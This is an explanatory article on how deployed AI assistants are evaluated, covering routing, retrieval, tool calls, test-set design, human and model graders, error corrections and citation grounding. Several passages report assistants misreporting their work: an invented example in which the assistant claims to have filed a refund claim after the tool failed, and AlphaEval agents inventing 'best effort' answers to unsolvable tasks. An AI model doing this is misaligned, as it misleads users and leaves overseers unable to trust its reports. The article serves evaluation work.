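# Evaluating deployed AI assistants: grounding, tool use, refusals and reliability

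## What a deployed assistant consists of and what can be measured

A deployed AI assistant is a product that answers questions and carries out small tasks for people who write or speak to it in ordinary language. Companies run assistants for their customers and staff, and public bodies have begun to do the same. The British government's GOV.UK Chat, for example, answers questions about public services. The core of the product is a language model, a program that developers train on very large amounts of text to produce fluent text. Developers add other software around the model, such as a search engine over approved documents, connections to booking or payment systems, rules that sort incoming requests, filters that block certain content, and the screen that shows the reply.

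Evaluating an assistant means measuring how well the whole system works for the people who use it. This is hard because a fault in any part can spoil the reply, and the reply may still read well, since fluent writing is what language models do most dependably.

### The model and the product

Everyday speech and official documents both blur the distinction between a model and a system. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and read more than 80 regulatory and technical documents, and found the boundary poorly drawn in most of them. They propose a workable distinction, in which the model consists of its trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. The system consists of one or more models plus an interface, the configuration and any further components. The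 system prompt (standing instructions that the developer supplies with every conversation) and the database that the assistant searches are therefore outside the model. A filter can fall on either side, depending on whether it has trained parameters of its own. Vendors add to the confusion when they bundle a model with filters and a system prompt and sell the package as a "model".

The distinction between a model and the components added to it has had legal consequences. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case about a chat application called AlienChat. The court held the application's developers, rather than the underlying model, responsible for obscene output because it found that components they had added had caused the output.

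It also matters for measurement. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a programming assistant made by the AI company Anthropic, complained that it had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the product. The first lowered the default amount of reasoning the model did before replying. The second, meant to save computing costs, had a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The third added a line to the system prompt that capped the length of replies. When engineers later tested the prompt line by line, one evaluation showed a 3% drop from that line. The changes did not affect the programming interface through which other developers reach Anthropic's models directly, so anyone who tested the models that way in those weeks would have missed the problems.

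### One request from start to finish

In an invented example, a rail company's assistant receives this message: "My train arrived 47 minutes late. Do I get money back, and can you claim it for me?" The passenger has signed in and holds a £40 single ticket that the company sold. Under its current rules, the company refunds half the fare for a delay of 30 to 59 minutes and the full fare for a delay of an hour or more, provided it receives the claim within 28 days. So the passenger should get £20, and the company's claims system should end up with one claim for that amount.

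The message first goes to the router, the component that decides which model, tool or kind of response handles a request. The router has to detect that the passenger wants both an answer and an action. A small assistant might do this with a handful of rules, but a large one has many more options to choose from. *Scaling Enterprise Agent Routing* (Gillespie and Perry, 2026) describes a workplace assistant that picks among 110 specialised agents with 584 tools between them.

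The next step is retrieval, which means fetching documents or web pages for the model to use in its answer. The assistant searches the company's help pages and passes the delay rules to the model. The train's recorded arrival time is not on any help page, so the model looks it up with a tool call, a structured request to outside software. A second tool call will submit the claim once the passenger agrees. The model writes its reply using the rules and the arrival time. A safety filter then checks the draft, for example for another customer's personal data, and either passes it or replaces it with a refusal. Finally, the interface displays the text, a link to the rules and a button marked "Confirm claim".

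Products vary the order of these steps, and many repeat the middle ones several times, but the general structure is common. *A practical blueprint for evaluating conversational AI at scale* (Kulkarni, Bhatawdekar and Garcia, 2025) describes much the same steps behind the single text box of Dropbox Dash, a workplace search assistant, and reports that a small change to any step could disrupt the final answer in ways nobody predicted.

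Each step can fail and leave a presentable reply behind.

| Step | Hidden fault | What the passenger reads |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | The router treats the message as a question only, so the claims tool never opens | "Yes, you are due £20. You can claim online within 28 days." |
| Retrieval | The search returns last year's rules, when refunds began at 60 minutes | "Sorry, delays of under an hour do not qualify," with a link to the old page |
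| Tool call | The claims system returns an error, which the model ignores | "I have submitted your claim for £20." |
| Writing | The model has the right page and applies the wrong band | "You are due a full refund of £40." |
| Safety check | The filter mistakes a refund request for attempted payment fraud | "For your security, I can't discuss payments here." |
| Display | The phone layout hides the confirmation button | "Your claim for £20 is ready." |

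Checking answers only against their sources would miss the retrieval fault. The reply matches the page it links to, so its grounding, the degree to which the sources support its claims, is perfect, but its accuracy, which depends on the facts regardless of the source cited, is zero. The tool-call fault requires a different check. Anthropic's January 2026 guide, *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, distinguishes the transcript of a conversation from its outcome. An assistant may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. In the rail passenger's case, checking the outcome means looking in the claims system.

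### Turning behaviour into numbers

A test set is a fixed collection of requests that evaluators give the assistant, each with criteria for success. The rail company's test set might contain 200 messages, including the one above, the same question about a 12-minute delay, and one from a passenger who bought the ticket elsewhere.

The statement of success is often a reference answer, a response written or approved by someone who knows the facts. For the 47-minute delay, it would include the £20, the 28-day limit and an offer to file the claim. The assistant's answer can be worded differently as long as it gives the same facts. If the request calls for an action, the reference also describes the result the action should produce, in this case one new claim for £20 against the right booking.

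The error rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, so 10 failures in 200 attempts is 5%. The rate means little without knowing what the evaluators counted as a failure. For example, the routing fault in the table produces a true statement about money but ignores half of what the passenger asked. Evaluators would count that as a failure under a strict scheme but not under a lenient one.

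A human rating is a judgement that a person makes under written instructions, such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a score from 1 to 5 for clarity. Graders of every kind make mistakes, and a badly chosen set of questions can give misleading results even when the grading is perfect.

### Before release, in a pilot, in live use

Evaluators can take these measurements in three settings, and each yields something that the other two cannot.

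Before release, they control the conditions. They can send the same 200 messages to the old version and the new one and attribute any difference to whatever changed. They can simulate a claims system that has gone offline, or a customer who tries to claim for a stranger's journey, without anyone losing money. Such tests can also be quick. Kulkarni and colleagues report that Dropbox ran about 150 fixed queries against every proposed code change and got results in under ten minutes. But somebody has to think of the questions or find them, and real passengers misremember the length of the delay, ask about two journeys at once or paste in half an email. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report from the US standards institute NIST, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) say more generally that controlled tests cannot account for the dynamics of real use.

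A pilot puts the assistant in front of a limited number of people while evaluators can still watch them and ask questions. It is particularly useful for finding out what people understood and what they did next. A passenger who reads "Your claim for £20 is ready" might close the app, thinking the claim had been submitted. The log would show an ordinary end to the conversation, and evaluators would learn of the misunderstanding only through an interview or questionnaire. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, by Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, describes NIST's first ARIA exercise, which tried a version of this. Five organisations submitted seven applications, and the evaluators combined model testing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave) and field testing. Annotators labelled the dialogues and testers completed questionnaires, so the evaluators could compare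 expert judgements with users' impressions. NIST wrote the scenarios, which included meal planning and avoiding television spoilers, so the exercise was somewhat less realistic than one in which people bring their own problems. Pilots are also small enough to miss rare faults. A fault that occurs in one conversation in a thousand has about an 82% chance of never appearing in a pilot of 200.

Live monitoring covers a large volume of real use. It shows what people ask, in what proportions, and how the assistant's behaviour changes when the company rewrites a help page or a supplier updates the model. It also reveals faults that occur only in conditions no tester reproduced. The Claude Code bug that deleted earlier reasoning appeared only after a session had been idle for more than an hour. According to Anthropic, the bug got past human and automated code review, several kinds of software test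 and internal use by staff, and engineers took more than a week to confirm the cause. User reports had pointed to the problem.

The drawback is that users encounter the problem first. Live questions also have no reference answers, so a dashboard can show that conversations are getting longer but not whether the answers are wrong. Few users bother to complain. Reading conversations to learn more can intrude on privacy, a concern that participants in NIST's workshops raised and that Rao and colleagues list among the barriers to monitoring. Rao and colleagues also sort monitoring into six categories, including whether the system still functions as intended, whether its infrastructure maintains service, and how people interact with it. Human interaction took up a larger share of the workshop discussions than of the published literature, which may mean that research has neglected it.

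These settings can overlap. In an A/B test, a company gives different versions to different groups of live users and compares, for example, how many finish a claim. The test has the realism of live use and some of the control of a laboratory. It can take days or weeks to give a clear result, and the company cannot tell from a difference in completed claims alone what caused it.

### What a single score conceals

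Suppose the rail assistant passes 180 of its 200 test messages. Its score is 90% whether all 20 failures come from one outdated help page or from a claims tool that fails while the assistant reports success. If the help page is the cause, an editor can fix the problem within hours by deleting it. If the claims tool is the cause, the company is misleading its customers and ought to switch the tool off.

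A single score can also leave every team thinking that its own part is fine. If each of the six steps in the table works 98% of the time and failures at different steps are independent, all six succeed in about 89% of cases (0.98⁶), and roughly one passenger in nine encounters a fault.

The remedy is to test the parts as well as the whole. *AgentWeave* (2026), a study of how assistants choose tools, recommends measuring routing separately from the model's reasoning. Otherwise, evaluators may blame a good router for the model's errors, or fail to notice that a router discards tools the task requires because a capable model compensates. But component scores are not enough to judge the whole product. In the same study, keeping more of the original candidate tools available to the model did not by itself predict a successful result. *Set-Valued Routing for Language-Model Agent Systems* (2026)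 likewise says of its own routing test that sending a request to the right place does not guarantee a correct final answer or a safe action. A component can also improve one aspect of the system while worsening another. *RADE* (2026), a framework for managing such systems, gives the example of a human checker who prevents severe failures but makes the assistant too slow to use. It therefore treats the cost and safety of a completed answer as properties of the whole system.

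### Ranking errors by whether the user can notice them

A team at Adobe has published one way of holding both views together. Maharaj, Arbour and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation and Incident Prevention in an Enterprise AI Assistant*, describe an assistant for marketing staff that answers questions from product documentation and looks up figures in a customer's own data. They grade its errors by what the user can do about them:

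- **Severity 0:** the answer looks right but is wrong.
- **Severity 1:** the answer looks wrong, and rephrasing the question does not help.
- **Severity 2:** the answer looks wrong, and the user can recover by rephrasing.

For the rail passenger, "You are due a full refund of £40" is a Severity 0 error, and so is the claim that was never submitted. An error message that reappears however the passenger words the request is Severity 1. A reply about lost property that is corrected on the second attempt is Severity 2. The Adobe team concentrates on Severity 0 errors and aims to keep them below 5%. One reason to prioritize them is that people don't complain about errors they can't detect, so these errors won't show up in user feedback and somebody has to look for them.

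Whether an answer "looks wrong" depends on who is looking. A frequent traveller would spot the £40 at once. Maharaj and colleagues acknowledge this difficulty and break the judgement into a decision tree of narrower questions, which ordinary annotators can answer more consistently. Experts settle the disagreements. Even with a decision tree, the scale ranks errors by how visible they are, not by the size of the loss, so an unnoticed mistake of £1 and one of £1,000 both count as Severity 0.

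The team uses the severity of failures to decide which to fix first, and the component responsible to decide where to work. In-house experts try to break the assistant and trace each failure to its source. *Raising the bar with AI Assistant in Adobe Experience Platform* (Krishnan and Maharaj, 2025) explains that the source may be a missing document, a badly configured search or something the model made up. The repair need not involve the model. Earlier work by the same team found that clearer explanations and a better interface could bring gains comparable to those from a model upgrade.

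Adobe keeps a holdout set of real, expert-labelled queries to stop one team's repair from breaking another team's component. Nobody may use these queries during development, and Adobe refreshes them every quarter. A new component goes live only if the whole assistant does at least as well on the queries with the component as without it.

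## Choosing the test questions and grading the answers

Adobe can fill its holdout set with real queries because its assistant already has users. A team preparing its first release has no users, and a team with users may not be allowed to read their queries. Evaluators therefore also take questions from experts, language models and people trying to make the assistant fail. The choice of questions can greatly affect the score. In one university's tests, changing only the questions lowered a search system's score by at least 29 percentage points.

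### Where the questions come from

Questions from live traffic come closest to what people want, and they include real spelling mistakes. But they also reflect what people expect the current assistant to do. Passengers who found out last year that the rail assistant cannot change a booking have stopped asking it to, so this year's messages would understate that gap. A sample from a quiet week would also contain no questions about strikes.

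Experts can write questions about the most important rules and supply the right answers at the same time. But because they know the subject, they use the company's own terms and ask one complete question at a time, which passengers often don't do.

The easiest way to produce test questions is to give a language model the help pages and have it write questions that the pages answer. In *Beyond Benchmark Scores*, Kucia and Gawlik (2026) compared such questions with real ones while building an assistant for students at the Warsaw University of Technology. Google's Gemini Notebook generated 1,851 questions from one faculty's web pages and documents, and 89 students supplied 322 through a survey. The generated questions averaged 15.7 words and the students' 6.8. A typical generated question asked what administrative conditions a student must meet to register for the next semester, while a student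 might write "Timetable?". The generated questions drew on 165 sources. The students' answerable questions drew on 53, and a quarter of those questions were about the academic calendar. No single page answered 49% of the students' questions, because they needed live data or personal details, or were too vague. The generated set had no such questions, so it could not test whether the assistant declines when it should.

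The difference changed which search method looked best. A hybrid method, which matches both meaning and keywords, put the right page among its first five results for 90% of the generated questions, ahead of two methods that match meaning alone. On the students' questions it did so for only 53%, no better than the others. It also took 2.7 seconds per search, compared with 0.33 seconds for the fastest method. A program that returned the same five popular pages every time would have scored 54.5% on the students' questions, level with the best of the three methods.

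The survey may account for some of this gap, since people filling in a form probably write more briefly than people who want an answer. The direction of the gap is still believable, since *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation* (2025) also reports that real search queries are shorter than generated ones.

People or programs write adversarial questions to find failures. For instance, *SciIntBench* (2026) tests whether models respect research-integrity norms under five framings of the request, one of them covert. The failure rate on such questions shows how often the assistant fails when testers are trying to make it fail. It can't be used to estimate how often ordinary users encounter failures, because nobody knows what share of them behave like the testers.

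### Drawing the sample

In a random sample, every conversation from the chosen period has the same chance of selection. The sample resembles the traffic, apart from chance variation, but contains few rare cases. Stratified sampling solves this by dividing the conversations into groups and drawing a set number from each.

Suppose 70% of the rail assistant's conversations concern timetables, 20% refunds, 8% lost property and 2% help for disabled passengers. A random sample of 200 would include only about four conversations from the smallest group, so evaluators could instead draw 50 from each. If they found one failure in the timetable conversations, five in refunds, two in lost property and 15 in help for disabled passengers, the plain average of the four failure rates would be 11.5%, but that counts every group equally. Weighting each rate by the group's share of traffic gives 4.3% for the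 service as a whole. The company needs that figure and also the 30% failure rate for disabled passengers, which the overall figure hides because the group makes up so few of the conversations.

All this assumes that the company is allowed to read the conversations. A passenger explaining a missed train may mention a hospital appointment or a child's school. Deleting names and booking numbers removes some of the risk, but the remaining details can still identify a person. Rewriting the message to remove those details also removes the quirks that made it worth sampling.

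Privacy also limits who can do the grading. Many evaluators use a model grader, a language model that scores another system's answers (researchers often call this LLM-as-a-judge). If an outside company runs the grader, every graded conversation goes to that company. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* that health providers that aren't allowed to send protected patient information to outside services can run smaller, specially trained graders on their own premises.

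### AlphaEval and the work of seven companies

Researchers can also ask the organisations that hold the data to help build the test. Lu, Xu and colleagues (April 2026) built *AlphaEval* with the help of seven companies that use AI agents, which are assistants that carry out work in many steps. It contains 94 tasks in six fields, from screening job applicants to calculating visit dates in a clinical trial.

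The team spent about a month with each company and met its staff at least weekly. The companies' first descriptions of their needs were often misleading. A clinical-data firm said it wanted to convert Word documents into structured files, but the team learned in the meetings that the work involved identifying the phases of a trial, extracting the rules that trigger each form, matching fields and checking constraints. The team then took a self-contained task from the longer workflow and agreed on a reference answer with the firm's experts. It left the request as vague as it originally was, since handling vague requests is part of the job. Each company's tasks went through three or four rounds of revision.

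The tests ran six models inside four commercial products, in 14 combinations. The best combination, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in OpenAI's Codex. GPT-5.2 scored 39.47 in Claude Code and 54.91 in GitHub Copilot. The absolute scores are already dated because newer models have come out, but the gaps between products are a strong reason to test the product people will use.

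The average also hides differences between the six fields, because it weights them equally. On procurement tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 did better in Copilot and Cursor (88.09 in both) than in Claude Code (83.35), so a purchasing department that followed the overall ranking would choose the wrong product. When a procurement problem had no solution, most agents invented a "best effort" answer. Scores for screening applicants never exceeded 38.91, but the reference answers were one organisation's actual interview choices, so an agent that disagreed with them was not necessarily wrong.

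Few companies evaluate their products this thoroughly. Lu and colleagues surveyed 27 AI product companies and found that 63% had little confidence that model updates improved their products. About a quarter had no explicit evaluation criteria, and 70% left testing to developers as a side task.

### Testing the model is not testing the product

In most published tests, evaluators send questions to the model through its programming interface, or API, which is faster and cheaper than typing them into the chat product. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, sent the same questions both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Accuracy averaged 3.4 percentage points higher through the API. The ranking of the systems also changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.52, where 1 would mean the same order. On WinoGrande,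 which tests whether a model can work out what a pronoun refers to, Claude Sonnet 4.6 beat the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 by five points through the API but scored slightly below it in the chat product.

Changing the API settings did not reliably remove the gap. When the researchers added system prompts that others had published as the products' own, the average size of the gap went from 6.5 points to 6.4. They could not confirm that the API and the product ran exactly the same version of each model, so version differences may explain some of the gap. A company outside the laboratory can't confirm this either, so the practical conclusion is the same.

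In that experiment, web search was switched off or the model was told not to use it. The gap can be far larger when search is available. In *Sources of Truth*, Nguyen, Noorily and colleagues (2026) audited the sources that three free products cite in answer to mental health questions. They used 20 questions in English and three of those in six other languages, each with and without the added request "List your Sources." Annotators ran every version five times in each product and recorded 15,942 citations. Ten domains (roughly, websites) supplied 43.6% of the citations for the English questions. A few citations were absurd. A question about anxiety medication led to a citation of Wikipedia's page on mayonnaise, apparently because the name resembles the Mayo Clinic's.

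The team then put the same questions to a model from each company through its API.

| Product | Model tested through the API | Domains cited in English, product | Domains cited in English, model | Answers without citations, product | Answers without citations, model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | gpt-5.4-mini | 641 | 21 | 14.5% | 49.7% |
| Google AI Overview | gemini-3.5-flash | 468 | 457 | 7.1% | 9.7% |
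| Perplexity | Sonar | 221 | 174 | 0.3% | 0.0% |

OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini searched the web in only 50.3% of its 380 requests and cited 31 domains across all seven languages. Anyone who used it to study ChatGPT's sources would have reported a narrow list of mostly government sites that ChatGPT's users do not see. Google's model and product cited much more similar sources, although commercial health sites made up 25.7% of the product's English citations and 12.5% of the model's.

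The comparison has two weaknesses. OpenAI does not disclose which model serves free users, so gpt-5.4-mini may be the wrong one. The annotators were also told to rerun a question up to five times if the product gave no sources, while nobody retried the API requests. The retries lowered the products' share of answers without citations, but they cannot explain the difference in the range of sites used. When the English questions asked for sources, gpt-5.4-mini searched 99% of the time and still drew on a tiny set of sites.

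The gap may affect some aspects of an answer more than others. In *Challenges of Auditing*, Pu, Chang and colleagues (2026) put 50 patients' questions to ChatGPT and to the matching models through the API. With GPT-5.3, answers averaged 377 words in ChatGPT and 268 through the API. With GPT-5.4 and web search, ChatGPT and API answers shared only 11% of their cited pages, compared with 17–18% for repeated answers from the same route. The medical concepts in the answers differed much less. An API test may therefore be a fair guide to medical content but a poor one to sources, length or layout. The rail company can use API tests to help choose a model, but it should send the 200 test messages through the same router, search, filters and screen that passengers use.

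### Human graders

Once the answers are in, someone has to mark them, and competent people disagree. The simplest measure of agreement is the share of answers to which two graders give the same mark, but it can flatter them badly. If each grader marks 90% of answers correct at random, they will agree 82% of the time by luck. Cohen's kappa removes the luck:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

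Kappa measures how much two graders agree beyond what chance would produce. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If chance alone would produce about 82% agreement, two graders who agree on 88% of answers have a kappa of only 0.33.

Low agreement between graders often means that the instructions are unclear or that the question has no single right answer. *Thomson* (2026) recommends that experts grade independently before discussing anything, then resolve selected disagreements rather than review every case. Graders who confer first may agree only because one persuaded the other.

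Human agreement also limits what a model grader can show. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, reports a kappa of 0.54 between two experts and 0.52 between the model grader and an expert. A better grader would hardly help there, because the categories are hard to apply.

### Model graders

A model grader can mark thousands of answers overnight. Li and colleagues reviewed 134 healthcare studies that used one. Simple agreement with experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%, in the 13 studies that reported it, and kappa ranged from 0.59 to 0.88 in the ten that reported it. Graders did best with narrow questions, such as whether a record supports a particular statement, and worse with open-ended ones, such as whether a counselling reply is good.

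A grader's measured agreement with experts can depend heavily on which expert standard is used. One grader in the review matched at least one expert in 83% of cases but matched the majority of experts in only 51%. Agreement also differed between annotators in *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), where three model graders judged whether sources supported the claims in AI search answers. The graders agreed with one annotator on 90–95% of claims and with another, who labelled a different sample, on 80–90%. The second annotator accepted 12 claims that one grader had flagged as overstated.

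Some errors are systematic. Li and colleagues list preferences for the first of two answers, for longer answers, for fluent but weak reasoning and for answers from related models. Evaluators can swap the order of the answers, hide which model wrote them, control for length and combine graders from different companies. Combining graders matters in cases like AlphaEval, where Claude Opus 4.6 was both the grader and the top-scoring model. Lu and colleagues checked 1,000 of the grader's judgements and found that it agreed more with a lenient expert (kappa 0.78) than with a strict one (0.70). Favouritism probably doesn't explain the whole lead, since Claude Opus 4.6 also came first in procurement, where a program checked the answers.

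Agreement among several model graders is weaker evidence of accurate grading than it looks. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), three model graders scored how comprehensive legal analyses were, and they agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did. Yet each grader's scores correlated only weakly with the humans' average (0.16 to 0.33). The humans barely agreed with one another, so their average was an unreliable standard, but the graders' agreement could still have come from shared habits rather than accuracy.

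### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

The sensitivity of a grader that looks for unsupported claims is the share of unsupported claims it flags, and its specificity is the share of supported claims it passes. For example, a grader with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.93 might check 2,000 claims, of which 5% are unsupported.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsupported claims | 90 | 10 | 100 |
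| Supported claims | 133 | 1,767 | 1,900 |
| All claims | 223 | 1,777 | 2,000 |

The grader flags 11.2% of claims as unsupported, more than twice the true rate, and about 60% of its flags are false alarms. Most claims are supported, so even a small error rate among them produces more false alarms than there are real faults. The same grader would flag 7% of a perfect assistant's claims. If developers halved the true rate to 2.5%, the reported rate would fall only to 9.1%, and they might conclude that their work had achieved little.

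The reported rate is the sum of correct flags and false alarms:

reported rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

Solving for the true rate gives the correction:

true rate = (reported rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Here that is (0.1115 + 0.93 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.93 − 1) = 0.0415 / 0.83, or 5%. Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply it to model graders and add a confidence interval. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), for example, GPT-5.4 graded whether pairs of comments by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. Against human labels for 164 pairs, it had a sensitivity of 0.871 and a specificity of 0.968, and the study used those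 figures to correct its results for 65,704 pairs.

The correction is only as accurate as those two figures, which are estimated from answers that people have also marked. Suppose the 0.93 came from 100 supported claims, of which the grader passed 93. With a sample that small, the true specificity could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.86 to 0.97, and the corrected rate would range from zero to about 9%. When most claims are supported, it is therefore better to use most of the human labels on supported claims. It may be better still to drop the model grader. Lee and colleagues tried seven graders on Chatbot Arena, a collection of human votes between pairs of answers, and none was good enough for the corrected estimate to beat one based on the human labels alone.

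Reusing the grader's error rates for a different assistant is riskier still. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared two models on biology questions. One grader's value for sensitivity + specificity − 1, the denominator of the correction, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on the other's. Applying shared error rates to both models produced a confident estimate that the better model was worse. A company comparing two versions of its assistant should therefore have people check a sample of answers from each.

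### Allowing for chance

Even with perfect grading, another sample of questions would give a somewhat different score. A confidence interval expresses how different. If the assistant answers 90 of 100 randomly chosen questions correctly, the 95% interval by Wilson's method, a standard one for proportions, is about 83% to 94%. For an observed rate p from n answers, with z = 1.96, the formula is:

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

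Over many repetitions, about 95% of intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. With 900 correct answers out of 1,000, the interval narrows to 88–92%, so ten times as many questions make it about a third as wide. The calculation assumes a random sample of independent questions. It does not account for unrepresentative questions or a biased grader, so a thousand generated questions can produce a narrow interval even if passengers never ask questions like them.

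When two versions answer the same questions, evaluators learn more from the questions on which they differ. Suppose a new version raises the score from 90 to 94 out of 100 by fixing six failures and introducing two. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about 29% of the time, so evaluators would need more questions before calling the new version better.

Published confidence intervals can also be too narrow. Lu and colleagues ran their best combination three times and reported a 95% interval of 62.58 to 66.24, but that is the average plus or minus one standard deviation. The usual calculation for three runs gives roughly 60 to 69. That range includes the same model's scores in Cursor (61.85) and Copilot (61.31), so the order of those three products is uncertain. The model's score in Codex is still well below the range.

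## Whether the sources support the answer

Assistants that search the web or a collection of documents usually attach citations to their answers, often as numbered links. People tend to trust an answer more when it has citations, but few open the cited pages. To measure grounding, evaluators open each link and compare the page with the answer. This involves several choices, so two careful teams can arrive at very different percentages for grounding.

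### Checking one answer

Evaluators first split the answer into single claims. "You get half your fare back if you claim within 28 days" contains an amount and a deadline, and a page might support only one of them. Each claim also has to make sense on its own. *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants* (Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a model to replace pronouns and incomplete names before checking the claims. "It has to arrive within 28 days" would become "A delay claim has to reach the rail company within 28 days."

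The next step is to pair each claim with its citations. A link at the end of a paragraph may apply to the last sentence or to the whole paragraph, and the reader usually can't tell which. Liu, Zhang and Liang (2023), in *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines*, counted only links in the same sentence as the claim and left finer distinctions to later work.

Evaluators then fetch the cited pages, and a person or a model grader judges whether the text supports the claim. *Dr.Credit* (2026), a training method for research agents, requires its grader to use only the supplied sources and to take account of every number, date and condition in the claim. The grader should count a paraphrase as support, but not a shared topic or a plausible inference.

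Suppose the rail assistant's reply to the delayed passenger contains five claims and six citations.

| Claim | Cited page | Does the page support the claim? |
|---|---|---|
| A delay of 30 to 59 minutes earns half the fare back | Current delay rules | Yes |
| Passengers have 28 days to claim | Current delay rules | Yes |
| | Guide to claiming | Yes |
| Refunds arrive within 10 working days | Last year's passenger charter | Yes |
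| The refund goes to the card that paid for the ticket | Page on accepted cards | No, it does not mention refunds |
| | Old refunds page | No, the link is dead |
| Passengers can also claim by post | None | No page to check |

Liu and colleagues defined two measures that are still in common use:

citation recall = claims that their citations fully support / claims that need a citation

citation precision = citations that support their claim / all citations

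Three of the five claims have support, so recall is 60%. Four of the six citations provide support, so precision is 67%. Evaluators need both measures because an assistant could raise its recall by citing every page it can find, which would lower its precision. Under the 2023 rules, if two pages together support a whole claim but neither does so alone, both citations count towards precision.

Evaluators also have to decide which sentences need a citation. Liu and colleagues required one for almost every statement about the world, even "The Pope is Catholic", but not for questions such as "Would you like to learn more?" Tool use complicates this decision because a fact from a tool call, such as a train's arrival time, has no web page to cite.

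In early 2023, Liu and colleagues had human annotators apply these measures to four search products. In results that are now only of historical interest, citations fully supported 51.5% of the sentences, and 74.5% of the citations supported the sentence they were attached to.

### Four failures behind the percentages

Programs can easily detect dead links, but they also flag working ones, because many sites block automated visitors and open normally for people. In *Verified Misguidance*, Seo, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tried to fetch every page that ten models had cited. They retrieved the pages behind only 63% of the citations, and forums and blogs were the hardest to reach. They estimated that 2.1% to 15.5% of citations, depending on the model, pointed to pages that were really gone.

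The page on accepted cards is more misleading than a dead link. It opens, belongs to the right company and is about payments, so a passenger who glances at it will probably feel reassured. Only someone who reads it will notice that it doesn't mention refunds.

The claim about applying by post is true. The assistant found it on the company's FAQ page, which it retrieved but did not cite, so the passenger can't check the claim. Engineers can fix this by changing how the assistant attaches citations.

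Last year's charter does promise refunds within 10 working days, but the company has since extended the limit to 20, so the claim is false. Citation recall still counts this claim as a success and the true claim about applying by post as a failure.

### Working links and unsupported claims

A reader who checks only that a link opens and looks relevant will miss most of the failures reported in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The team tested 14 models as research agents, which search the web repeatedly and write a report with citations, on 130 questions from two existing test sets. For each pair of claim and citation, they recorded whether the link opened, whether the page was on topic and whether it supported the facts in the claim. Model graders made the last two judgements.

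For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% of the pages were relevant, but the pages supported only 39% (GPT-5 Mini) to 77% (Claude Opus 4.5) of the claims. All of GPT-5.4's links worked and 94% of its pages were relevant, yet only 48% of its claims were supported. The three open models often failed to produce a report with citations.

The researchers then varied the maximum number of tool calls for two of the models. More searching went with less support:

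| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4: claims supported | Claude Opus 4.6: claims supported |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 30 | 43.0% | 69.2% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 70 | 35.5% | 61.7% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout. Onweller and colleagues suggest that the models had too much material to combine accurately. That is plausible, but the method could also have produced some of the decline. The program applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the earlier uncited sentences as well. A writer who puts one link after four sentences may mean it to cover only the last one, and the other three could then fail the check. If the models used fewer links per sentence in longer reports, the score would fall even if they made no more mistakes. The grader also judged each citation separately, so a claim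 that needed two pages for full support could fail twice.

The relevance grader saw only the first 5,000 characters of each page, roughly 800 words. The paper does not state whether the support grader had the same limit. If it did, it would have treated any fact found only further down the page as absent and given it a zero, the same score it gave to uncertain facts and contradictions. Vykopal and colleagues avoided this problem by dividing the cited pages into short passages and giving their grader the five most relevant to each claim.

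There are other reasons for caution. The team reviewed between 50 and 100 of the support grader's judgements but reported no agreement rate, so nobody can correct the results for the grader's errors. The number of questions is also unclear. The paper reports that some models produced valid citations for 83.3% or 96.7% of questions, which is impossible with 130 questions but possible with 30. All six authors work in a commercial technology office at PricewaterhouseCoopers, a consultancy that made none of the models but isn't a disinterested academic group.

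The gap between relevance and support is probably real, because other teams using different methods also find many unsupported claims. The exact percentages and the slope of the decline are much less certain.

### Support in the wrong place

When a cited page doesn't support a claim, the assistant may not have invented the claim, so evaluators have to look beyond that page to find out where it came from. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) did this with real conversations. European data protection law entitles people to a copy of the personal data a company holds about them, so the researchers recruited 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek, who requested their chat histories and donated 171,264 conversations.

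A model split each answer that involved a web search into claims. A separate check then looked for support for each claim, first in the citations immediately after it, then in the answer's other citations, and finally in search results the assistant had retrieved but not cited. Adjacent citations supported 30% to 46% of claims. Uncited search results supported another 14% to 53% on ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. The check found no support for at least 15% to 20% of claims. These ranges cover both the donated conversations and a separate experiment in which 1,000 prompts were sent to the companies' models.

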